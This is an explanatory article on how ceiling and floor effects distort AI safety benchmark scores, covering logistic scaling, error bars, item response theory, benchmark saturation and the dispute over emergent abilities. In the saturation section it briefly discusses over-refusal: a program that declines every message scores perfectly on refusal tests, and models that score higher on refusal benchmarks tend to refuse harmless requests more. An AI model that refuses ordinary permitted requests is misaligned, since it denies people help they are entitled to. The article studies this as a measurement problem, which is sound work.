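# Ceiling and Floor Effects in Measures of AI Safety Progress

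## How a bounded score hides and invents change

A ceiling effect is the loss of visible differences between test-takers who score near a test's maximum. A floor effect is the same loss near the minimum, or near the chance level (the score that random guessing would earn). Both can affect any bounded metric, which is a score with a fixed minimum and maximum, such as a percentage.

Researchers express much of what they know about the safety of AI systems as percentages, such as the share of harmful requests a chatbot declines (its refusal rate), the share of adversarial attempts that get it to do what it should not (the attack success rate), and the share of dangerous tasks it can carry out. They then compare this year's model with last year's, or one company's with another's. Near 0 and 100 percent, these comparisons become misleading in ways that simple arithmetic can predict.

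Suppose a teacher gives a class twenty easy sums and ten pupils get all of them right. Some of the ten can also do long division, and one may be ready for algebra, but they all get the same mark. The teacher can still use the test as a threshold for who can add, but not to rank the ten or measure what they learn next term, because each of them will score 20 again. If the same class sits a university calculus paper, nearly everyone gets zero, including the strongest pupils.

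Real school tests tend to be easy. Ho and Yu, in *Descriptive Statistics for Modern Test Score Distributions*, collected score distributions from 14 US state testing programs for 2010 and 2011, including 174 distributions of raw scores (plain counts of points). In all 174, pupils earned more than half the available points on average, and the scores bunched toward the top with a long tail below (negative skew). An easy test can produce this shape even if nothing about the pupils is unusual. If pupils answer each of i items correctly with probability p, the skewness of their scores is (1 − 2p)/sqrt(i·p(1 − p)), which is negative whenever p is above one half.

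A score at the floor can still be informative. *How Do Test Scores at the Floor and Ceiling Affect Value-Added Estimates?* (Resch and Isenberg, 2014) examined pupils in a large urban school district who had scored at the bottom of the scale, and found that on average they scored at or near the bottom in other years too. The floor score therefore identified weak pupils, although it could not measure how far below the floor each of them stood.

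An AI benchmark scores models on a fixed set of questions or tasks, and it can hide differences between models near the top or bottom of its range. Three chatbots that decline 499, 500 and 500 out of 500 harmful requests look alike, even if they would behave differently on a harder set. Multiple-choice tests have a floor above zero because models can guess. With four options, a model that guesses every answer scores about 25 percent, and one that can answer 2 percent of the questions and guesses the rest scores about 26.5 percent. On most tests, that difference is too small to distinguish from noise.

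### Equal steps on the logistic curve

Behind a score, researchers usually suppose a latent ability: the underlying tendency or skill that they take the score to reflect. Latent ability has no obvious top. A percentage does, so any curve that turns the one into the other has to flatten out at both ends. The usual choice is the logistic curve,

p = 1/(1 + exp(−x)),

where x is the latent ability and p is the probability of passing an item. Solving for x gives

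x = log(p/(1 − p)),

the log-odds of the score. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds a bookmaker would recognize (a score of 80 percent is odds of 4 to 1), and its natural logarithm runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, with zero at 50 percent.

Now let a model improve by exactly one unit of x at a time.

| Latent ability x | Score | Gain over the previous step | Failures per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
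| 0 | 50% | – | 500 |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points | 269 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points | 119 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points | 47 |
| 4 | 98% | 3 points | 18 |
| 5 | 99% | 1 point | 7 |

The fifth step was as large as the first by construction, but a plot of the second column makes progress appear to run out. The last column gives a different impression, because the step from 98 to 99 percent removes more than half of the remaining failures. That is a large change in a safety test, where failures are what people worry about, but rounding the score can hide it.

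The low end of the same curve creates the opposite illusion. As x rises in equal steps from −5 to 0, the scores are 0.7, 1.8, 4.7, 12, 27 and 50 percent, so steady improvement looks like a long period of little progress followed by a sharp rise.

A bounded score can also make two models appear to converge when they are improving equally. Suppose model A goes from x = 0 to x = 1 while model B goes from x = 3 to x = 4. A's score rises from 50 to 73 percent and B's from 95 to 98. The gap between them shrinks from 45 points to 25, and someone reporting these scores would very likely say that A is catching up. Measured in x, however, A stays three units behind. The apparent convergence comes entirely from the curve flattening as it nears 100 percent.

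(Or rather, it does if the logistic curve is the right one. Log-odds are one scale among many and sometimes the wrong one. "Both gained equally" depends on a choice of scale just as much as "A is catching up" does.)

### Loftus and the interactions that vanish

Psychologists encountered this problem decades before anyone benchmarked language models, and they call it a problem about interactions. An interaction exists when the effect of one thing depends on another, for instance when a round of training helps model A more than it helps model B.

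Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, describes an imaginary memory experiment in which people study material under one of two conditions and try to recall it after 5 seconds and again after 20. Recall falls in both conditions, but by more percentage points in the second. Loftus accepts two of the natural conclusions, that the first condition gives better memory and that memory declines with time, but rejects the third, that forgetting is faster in the second condition. He draws four possible rising curves that link the quality of the stored information to the probability of a correct answer. With two of the curves, people lose information faster in the second condition; with another, they lose it at the same rate in both; and with the last, they lose it more slowly in the second. The recall data are identical in all four cases, so the data alone cannot show which condition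 leads to faster forgetting.

If the score always rises with the hidden quantity, a higher score means more of that quantity, whatever the shape of the curve. One kind of interaction, the crossover, is therefore safe. A scores below B before training and above B afterwards, and no stretching or squeezing of the scale can undo that reversal. Loftus points out that a researcher who knows only that the curve is S-shaped, as the logistic curve is, is in "no better shape" than one who knows only that it rises, because an S bends one way in its lower part and the other way in its upper part. A researcher who knows the exact curve and its parameters can avoid the problem by converting every score to the hidden scale and doing the analysis there.

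Models A and B both improved, and B is still ahead, whichever scale is used. Whether the gap between them shrank depends on the curve that relates scores to the property being measured.

Larger designs allow one more check. Suppose one factor has three levels (p, q, r), another has three (a, b, c), and their effects add on some hidden scale. If r + b is greater than q + c, and q + a is greater than p + b, then adding the inequalities and cancelling b and q shows that r + a must be greater than p + c. In one of the made-up tables in Loftus's paper, the first two inequalities hold (0.70 against 0.65, and 0.45 against 0.35) but the third fails (0.50 against 0.55). No rescaling can turn those numbers into two additive effects, so the interaction is real even though the researcher doesn't know the shape of the curve. *The monotonic linear model* (Dunn and Anderson, 2024) discusses how to test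 data statistically for interactions that a change of scale could remove.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, returned to the subject 33 years after Loftus and found that experimental psychologists were still mostly unaware of it. Their opening example, which they credit to Loftus, is a driver with 100 kilometres to go. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Whether the two accelerations count as the same improvement depends on whether one cares about speed or arrival time.

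One model of memory uses an S-shaped curve, in which the probability of recall is 1 − exp(−(information/50)^6). If two groups each lose 20 units of information, the group that starts at 70 units drops from almost 100 percent recall to 63 percent, and the group that starts at 60 drops from 95 percent to 23 percent. The groups looked nearly the same at first because both were near the ceiling, but after equal losses one appears to have forgotten about twice as much as the other. The same can happen in an AI test. Two models with refusal rates of 95 and 99.9 percent may look interchangeable until a stronger attack reduces their underlying resistance by the same amount.

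Wagenmakers and colleagues regard ceilings and floors as a symptom of a deeper problem, the nonlinear relation between a score and the quantity it measures. They show that this nonlinearity can distort comparisons even far from any limit. In a standard model of quick decisions, a change in average response time from 300 to 350 milliseconds reflects a far larger change in the quality of the evidence than a change from 600 to 650 does. Percentages are distorted less between roughly 30 and 70 percent, where the logistic curve is nearly straight, though the distortion is never quite zero.

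An experiment with two factors at two levels each yields three effects, one for each factor and one for their interaction. Loftus had cast doubt on the interaction. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) go further in *Buy three but get only two*, arguing that the smallest of the three effects is always uninterpretable.

### Pass marks and the percentage "proficient"

A percentage can also come from splitting a finer scale at one point, as American school accountability does. In a guide for Illinois school board members, John Gatta explains that a pupil there counts as proficient if she meets or exceeds a cut score on the state assessment, and that proficiency in this sense is a policy construct. The state then reports the percentage of pupils who are proficient.

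*The problem with "proficiency"* (Ho, 2008) showed that the percentage of proficient pupils depends on how many pupils score near the cut score, so it distorts the picture of change over time, of gaps between groups, and above all of change in those gaps. In a hypothetical example, two groups of pupils have bell-shaped scores, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. One group averages 55 and the other 45. Over some years every pupil gains 5 points, so the true gap stays at 10 points.

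| Cut score | Proficient before (higher / lower group) | Proficient after | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93% / 69% | 98% / 84% | 24, then 14 |
| 60 | 31% / 7% | 50% / 16% | 24, then 34 |

Officials would report that the gap nearly halved if they used the low cut score and that it grew by two fifths if they used the high one, even though the pupils and their gains are the same in both rows. Ho concluded that any serious analysis has to look at the whole distribution of scores, not just the share of pupils above a cut score.

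Many AI evaluations apply a cutoff to a graded result. A grader may rate a model's answers from 1 to 10 for harmfulness and count everything above 5 as a violation, or a ten-step task may count as passed only when the model completes every step. When an evaluator reports only the share of results above the cutoff, the choice of cutoff affects the trend.

### Why the error bars shrink when they should not reassure

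So far the scores have been exact. Real scores come from a finite number of items, and the standard error of a proportion measures how much a score would wobble if one drew a fresh set of n similar items:

standard error = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n).

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a single pass-or-fail outcome. It is largest when p is one half and falls toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1, because nearly every outcome is then the same. With 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.6 points at a score of 50 percent but only 0.3 points at 99 percent, so models near the ceiling have the shortest error bars on a chart.

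The small error bar near the floor or ceiling is misleading because the curve is also flat there. On the logistic curve, a small change in x moves the score by p(1 − p) times that change. Dividing the standard error of the score by this slope gives an uncertainty in x of 1/sqrt(n·p(1 − p)). The p(1 − p) term that shrinks the score's error bar is now in the denominator, so the uncertainty in x grows as the score approaches either limit.

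| Score on 1,000 items | Standard error in points | Standard error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 99% | 0.3 | 0.32 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 1.0 |

As a score rises from 50 to 99 percent, the error bar in points becomes five times narrower, but the uncertainty about the model's latent ability becomes five times wider. At a perfect score, the formula for the error bar in points wrongly gives an error of zero. A model that fails on average once in a thousand attempts will still pass all of 1,000 items about 37 percent of the time.

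*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the top scores on 60 language-model benchmarks, which ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. It deliberately widened the error bars by replacing n, the number of items, with its square root in the standard error formula, so that a handful of very large benchmarks would not appear extremely precise. If two models score 95 and 97 percent on 1,000 items, the ordinary formula puts the difference at 2.3 standard errors, which most people would call real. With the square root, the difference is 0.4 standard errors, and the models count as tied. Neither figure is really wrong, because the ordinary one describes sampling noise, while the other includes a judgment that a benchmark's nominal size overstates how much evidence it provides.

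### How much one test item reveals

The items of a test are not interchangeable, although the discussion so far has treated them as if they were. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that use item-by-item results to jointly estimate the difficulty of each item and the latent ability of each test-taker. Educational testing companies have used it for decades. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks, treating each prompt as an item and a safe response as a correct answer.

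They used the two-parameter version. The probability that a model passes an item is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ (theta) is the model's latent ability. The item's difficulty b is the ability at which a model passes half the time, and its discrimination a sets how sharply the pass probability rises around that point. With a = 1 and b = 0, this is the earlier logistic curve. A simpler version gives every item the same discrimination, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected it on all eight benchmarks based on their data.

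How much does one answer to one item reveal about θ? That depends on two things. The first is how strongly the pass probability responds to ability, which is the slope of the curve, aP(1 − P). The second is how noisy a single answer is, which is the variance P(1 − P). Statisticians define the Fisher information as the slope squared divided by the variance, and for this curve it comes to

information = a²P(1 − P).

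For an item with a = 1, the information is 0.25 when the model's ability matches the item's difficulty and P is 0.5. When the model's ability is four units above the item's difficulty, P is 0.98 and the information is 0.018. About fourteen such items provide as much information as one well-matched item.

A more discriminating item provides more information only near its own difficulty. Doubling the discrimination a from 1 to 2 quadruples the information at that difficulty, from 0.25 to 1. Four units above it, the item with a = 2 provides only 0.0013, less than a tenth of what the item with a = 1 provides there. A benchmark made of highly discriminating items of similar difficulty will therefore be excellent for one generation of models and nearly useless for the next.

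Information adds up over items, and the standard error of θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. (For n identical items with a = 1, this is the log-odds error in the table above.) A long test of items that every model passes is therefore still uninformative, because each item adds almost no information. Before fitting anything, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed the items on which all models got the same result and those with no usable answers, which left 5,067 of 5,255.

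The formula also suggests a remedy, adaptive testing, in which a program picks each item to suit the current estimate of the model's ability. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18 to 34 percent less error than ten random ones. The advantage faded as the tests got longer, and at 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The method can choose only among existing items, so if even the hardest prompt in the pool is easy for the newest model, no item will match its ability well.

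Using a single θ assumes that safety is a single underlying trait, which it does not seem to be. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for common factors behind the models' abilities on the eight benchmarks, one factor explained 47 percent of the variance and three explained 77 percent.

### The limit, saturation, stagnation and mastery

People say a model has "maxed out" a test, or that a test is "dead", in largely unrelated situations.

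A score is at its mathematical limit when it is the highest or lowest possible, such as 500 or 0 out of 500. One model can reach that limit while the test still clearly separates others that score 80% and 70%.

A test is saturated when its best-scoring models are near the highest achievable score and can no longer be told apart. That maximum can be below 100 percent. If 4 percent of the answers in the key are wrong, a flawless model scores about 96 percent, and the best models will cluster there. Akhtar and colleagues found signs of saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied.

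Top models' scores can also cluster at a low level, such as 12 percent, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. The cause may be the models themselves, noisy grading, or a flaw in the test, such as repetitive items, and the scores can separate when a new kind of model arrives. In practice, stagnation is hard to distinguish from saturation because nobody knows for certain where a test's real ceiling lies. Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index rises as the top scores get closer together, so it can be high in either case.

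To say that a model has mastered a task is to make a claim about its ability outside the test. Akhtar and colleagues accept that a task may be considered solved once its benchmark saturates, but only if the benchmark was valid. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives a reason for caution. Its experiments split benchmarks into items that the three best earlier models had all solved and items that they had not, then tried to predict newer models' performance on the harder items from only the transcripts of easier items they had answered correctly. The newer models had identical scores on those easier items. A language model that compared their transcripts in pairs still predicted their ability on the harder items with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used scores alone, so the transcripts revealed differences in ability that the scores did not. The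 method is not yet dependable. In mathematics and science it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten periods, and it underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025.

On safety tests, a perfect score can be even further from mastery. A one-line program that answers every message with "I can't help with that" declines 100 percent of harmful requests, but it has mastered nothing, because it also declines every harmless one. Real models show a milder form of this problem. In the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, models that did better on two widely used tests of refusal, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77).

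## Emergent abilities: exact-match scores near zero

A score of zero can be as ambiguous as a perfect score. The best-known dispute over scores at the floor is about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays at chance level up to some model size and then rises well above it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

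Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples of emergent abilities. On short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA scored close to zero while training compute (the number of operations used in training) grew by several orders of magnitude. Scores then jumped at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for LaMDA. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

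One case shows how easily people misread a floor. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, GPT-3 stayed at chance even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the architecture or training objective and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that redesign.

If abilities do appear suddenly as models grow, a developer who tests a small model for skill at deception and finds none has learned little about the next model. Wei and colleagues named inadvertent deception and harmful content synthesis among the risks that might exist only in future models. They also recognized that the model size at which an ability appears can vary. On 14 tasks where LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion were near chance, a PaLM model with 62 billion scored above chance.

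### How a long answer creates a floor

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the scoring rule produces many of these jumps. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An exact-match score gives a model 1 if every token of its answer agrees with the key and 0 otherwise. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. For ten tokens:

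| Chance of getting one token right | Exact-match score | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts the exact-match score by less than 3 points, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts the score by 32. The number of wrong tokens falls by two each time.

To connect p with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues start from the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct one. Many studies have found that this loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power of model size. With N parameters, a constant c and a negative exponent α,

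loss per token = (N/c)^α

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

exact match ≈ p^L = exp(−L·(N/c)^α).

Suppose α is −0.5, so that a model four times larger has half the loss. A ten-token answer then needs a model 100 times larger than a one-token answer does to reach the same score. On a logarithmic size axis, the two curves have the same shape, but the curve for the longer answer is further to the right. If an experimenter tests the same few models on both tasks, scores on the shorter answer may be halfway up the curve while scores on the longer one are still at the floor. The order in Wei and colleagues' list fits this, since GPT-3 began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit numbers at 175 billion.

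Small test sets make the floor look even flatter. If a model has a 0.5 chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, it will get about one in 1,024 ten-token answers fully right. On a test of 100 items, it will score exactly zero about 91 percent of the time and appear unable to do the task. On a test of 10,000 items, it would get about ten right on average.

The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that mishandles one carry in a sum will probably mishandle others. When errors cluster like this, more answers are entirely right than p^L predicts. In the extreme case, where a model gets either all ten tokens right or all ten wrong, the exact-match score is p and the artificial floor disappears. The formula is therefore a better guide to the shape of the effect than to its exact size.

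### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After seeing two worked examples, the models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores for answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. By this measure, performance improved steadily with size.

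They also kept exact match and generated more test problems, which made lower accuracies detectable. Every model in the family then scored above chance on both tasks, including those that had seemed to have no ability, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. This second test is in some ways more convincing because it keeps the disputed metric.

The next step was a survey of BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks. It used an "emergence score", which divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change in its results from one model size to the next. At most 5 of 39 BIG-Bench metrics showed possible emergence on this score. In Wei's hand-annotated list of emergent abilities, more than 92 percent of the cases came from two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if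 the model puts the most probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise.

The 92 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends partly on how many tasks used those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that BIG-Bench often scores one task with several metrics, and that the jumps did not appear under the others. They could test this directly on the LaMDA family, where jumps under multiple-choice grade disappeared when they rescored the same tasks with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probabilities a model assigns and the truth. They also suspected that chance had produced some of the published cases, because at least 220 tasks, some 40 metrics and about 10 model families give nearly 90,000 combinations in which a surprising curve could appear.

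Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any:

- Small networks that compress and rebuild photographs improved smoothly in average squared error as they grew. When the researchers counted only images with an error below a cutoff of 0.003 or 0.004, an ability to rebuild images seemed to appear abruptly.
- Transformers (the type of network behind language models) classified handwritten characters with steadily rising accuracy. Requiring three correct classifications in a row produced a jump.
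- An older type of image network read single handwritten digits better and better with size. Requiring it to read six, eight or ten digits without a mistake again produced a jump.

The first of these works like the school cut score, but with image error instead of test marks. Together they prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. The paper does not claim that they prove this, and it explicitly leaves open the possibility that language models have some emergent abilities.

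Schaeffer and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Schaeffer was bolder in public than in the paper, suggesting in an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI that people could perhaps stop worrying that larger models will be unpredictable. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

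### Disputes over partial credit

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of the objection, writing that exact match on long answers could make small, compounding improvements look like emergence. They also measured cross-entropy loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were near chance. But they considered the choice of metric at best an incomplete explanation, because many of their examples are classification tasks. On MMLU the answer is a single letter, so L is 1 and the p^L argument does not apply.

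For such tasks Schaeffer and colleagues rely on the other half of their account, the step in multiple-choice grade. When the probability on the correct option of a two-option question rises from 49 to 51 percent, the grade jumps from 0 to 1. This explains a jump on one question, but a benchmark averages over hundreds or thousands of questions, and its average will jump only if many of them cross the threshold at about the same model size. The step in the grade does not explain why they do.

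*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), disputes that the arithmetic jumps vanish. One of its objections concerns edit distance, which rewards resemblance to the right answer rather than skill at arithmetic. For example, the sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has one wrong token, so it loses little credit, even though its answer is off by 7,000.

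The complaint that a sum with three-quarters of its digits right is useless is fair if one wants to know how well a model adds. It matters less to the argument about forecasting, because Schaeffer and colleagues needed a measure that changes visibly while exact match stays at zero, and the share of correct digits does.

Berti and colleagues also object that the chart with the enlarged test set plots accuracy on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from below 10 percent to nearly 100 look gentle. They ask whether this isn't still a significant jump. The rise is certainly large, but whether it was sudden depends on the scale, as Loftus would have predicted, and on which models exist. Schaeffer and colleagues had no model to test between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap, so neither a linear nor a logarithmic axis can show how accuracy changed between those sizes.

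The survey's arithmetic example shows improvement speeding up with model size when measured in percentage points and slowing down when measured in log-odds, and neither reading is the true one. On three-digit addition, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 1 percent, a 13-billion model 8 percent and a 175-billion model 80 percent. Accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points per doubling of size between the first two models and by about 19 between the last two. In log-odds, the gain per doubling fell from 1.9 units to 1.0. The 1 percent figure could be well off if the test was small, which would change the log-odds comparison but not the percentage-point one.

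A third objection is that the emergence score can be low for a series most people would call a jump. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5, far below the cutoff of 100 that they attribute to Schaeffer and colleagues. That cutoff does not appear in the 2023 paper's text, but the example still supports the objection.

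A few tasks are harder for the metric explanation to account for because their scores jump even with partial credit. Berti and colleagues, drawing on Wei's analysis, list modular arithmetic, periodic elements, French–English translation and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet. The translation case is the least secure because its metric, BLEU, gives partial credit but is far from linear. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a perfect three-word translation can score zero because it contains no four-word sequence to match. In their simulations, BLEU fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5 to 10 percent. A jump in BLEU therefore does not rule out smooth improvement in the underlying ability.

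### A threshold in the training loss

The debate so far has been about the vertical axis of the chart. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) changed the horizontal axis to pre-training loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of its training text. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On all 12 datasets, models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

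On eight of the datasets, performance improved from the start. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous metrics. The average probability on the correct option also stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve before it, but they argue that this improvement did not reflect any knowledge of the answers. Take a four-option test whose correct answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D. A model that always puts all its probability on A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives each option 25 percent gets 0.75. Neither model knows anything about the questions, so guessing alone can bring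 the score as low as 0.75. The tested models got below that only after the loss had passed the threshold.

They apply the same reasoning to Schaeffer and colleagues' LaMDA result, in which using the Brier score had made the jumps disappear. They find that only the largest LaMDA model does better than chance on the four tasks, so the ability again looks emergent. This finding depends on their guess that the published scores had been divided by the number of options. If the guess is right, most of the smooth curve that was taken for growing ability showed performance worse than chance.

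This is good evidence that a floor can remain under a continuous score. It is weaker evidence for sudden jumps, because the curves climb gradually once loss falls below 2.2. Schaeffer and colleagues set out to explain both the sharpness and the unpredictability of emergent abilities, and Du and colleagues' results mainly support the unpredictability. Du and colleagues also did not rescore the GSM8K sets, which require several steps of reasoning and an exact final answer, so the p^L effect could account for some of the flat stretch there. The value 2.2 is specific to their training text and tokenizer, and losses of models trained on other text are not directly comparable.

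### Hundreds of runs of the same model

Almost every chart in this debate shows one model at each size, but training starts from random numbers, so a different random seed gives a different model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied the seed's effect by training small Transformers 200 times at each size on an addition task and 250 times on a counting task. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

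At many sizes the runs split into two clusters, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. A researcher who followed a single seed across sizes might see either a sudden jump or a fairly straight line, even with the same data and settings. The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs that passed 20 percent accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs mostly rose gradually.

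In an invented example, the chance of a successful run is 10, 30, 60 and 90 percent at four increasing model sizes. A lab that trains one model at each size has a 71 percent chance of seeing failures up to some size and successes at every larger size. The lab would then report a threshold, but another lab repeating the work could find the threshold at a different size.

Exact match could have created the clusters, so Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous error, the loss on the worst token of each answer, averaged over answers. This measure is still strict, close to exact match, but it has no cutoff, and the clusters remained. They also randomized the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU practice questions. With 10 percent practice questions, some runs ended near zero on MMLU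 and others at or above the 25 percent that guessing would give. The distribution of the runs' loss on MMLU also had more than one peak (p < 0.001 against the hypothesis of a single peak), while the distribution of their loss on ordinary training text had only one.

Those two groups differed mostly in whether a model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format at all. This is a real difference between models, but a less interesting one than knowledge of law or chemistry. It may also help explain Du and colleagues' threshold, since MMLU scores tend to jump when a model learns the format.

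Size still mattered in these experiments. On the addition task, successful runs appeared abruptly once a network had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer, which was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. So there was a minimum size, but it was smaller than the size at which a typical chart would have shown the ability emerging. Nobody has trained a frontier model from hundreds of seeds, so it is unknown how far the clustering extends to that scale.

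The survey by Berti and colleagues covers two further results on sharp transitions. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large web corpus and found sharp transitions in how well models learned the facts, even when they measured loss. Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six others and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. The two results are compatible, because combining thousands of models from many developers would blur individual thresholds.

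*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports a sudden change in the number of correct words that a tiny model produces during training, while its loss declines smoothly. The model writes one character at a time, and a word counts as correct only if all its letters are right. The probability of a correct word is therefore p^L again, so the result adds little to the case for real jumps.

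### Wrong options and the limits of smooth metrics

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that a metric that makes progress smooth does not also make it predictable on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who had earlier recommended continuous metrics, all worked on this paper, so they were partly correcting their own recommendation.

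The researchers tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and followed each question through the steps of scoring. The evaluator starts with the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer among everything it could write next, converts this to a share of the probability on the listed options, and then checks whether the correct option has the largest share. At each step, the researchers measured how closely the value for a single question tracks training compute.

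On the science test ARC Challenge, about 90 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. That share fell to 40 percent once the calculation included the wrong options. It barely changed with the Brier score and fell further with accuracy.

One of their examples shows why. A model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over the three wrong options, at 0.2 each, but wrong if it all falls on one of them. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers too, question by question, and these can vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability on the correct answer. Errors in these forecasts do not cancel when averaged over the test.

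Du and colleagues had made a related point against using loss on the correct answer alone. A model can assign a higher probability to every option, right or wrong, without getting any better at choosing. Loss on the correct answer, the smoothest quantity in the chain, is therefore also the furthest from the ability people care about.

More recent work has not removed the difficulty. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) accepts that the choice of metric can reduce or increase apparent emergence, but says task performance is still hard to extrapolate even with carefully built metrics. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style account, describes emergent abilities but calls their suddenness contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says a claim of emergence should hold up when the metric, the prompt and the subset of test items are changed, and when the mechanism inside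 the model is examined. Few of the abilities on Wei's original list have been tested in all these ways.

### When only the exact answer counts

The evidence suggests that the metric accounts for most of the arithmetic jumps. The small GPT-3 models had some ability to add, which exact-match scoring detected on a larger test set, and partial-credit scoring showed that this ability grew with model size. Their scores of zero on a short test should not have been taken as evidence that they lacked the ability.

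The metric does not explain the clusters that Zhao and colleagues found between seeds, or the flat stretch that Du and colleagues found on MMLU and C-Eval when they scored models by the probability of the correct option. Both findings reflect the models themselves, even if format explains part of them. Whether they justify the word "emergent" depends on the definition. Du and colleagues require only a bend in the curve at a certain loss, while Berti and colleagues want evidence of a new mechanism inside the network, which researchers have found for only a handful of abilities.

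Exact match is still a reasonable score for tasks that fail if any part is wrong. A password with one wrong character does not work, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. If a harmful task has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that completes each step with probability 0.9 completes the task 35 percent of the time, and a potential victim should care about that overall rate. If the model learns to catch and repair half of its mistakes, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 and the whole task succeeds 60 percent of the time, so a modest improvement at each step produces a real jump in how often the task is completed.

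Exact-match scores near zero are poor predictors of the outcomes that exact match defines, so tests of dangerous capabilities that rely on them can fail to give early warning. A developer can keep exact match as the measure of harm and track success on each step separately, with enough trials to detect rare complete successes. Smaller models may also give some warning. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Snell and others in which models fine-tuned on an emergent task (given extra training on it) showed the ability at a smaller scale than they otherwise would.

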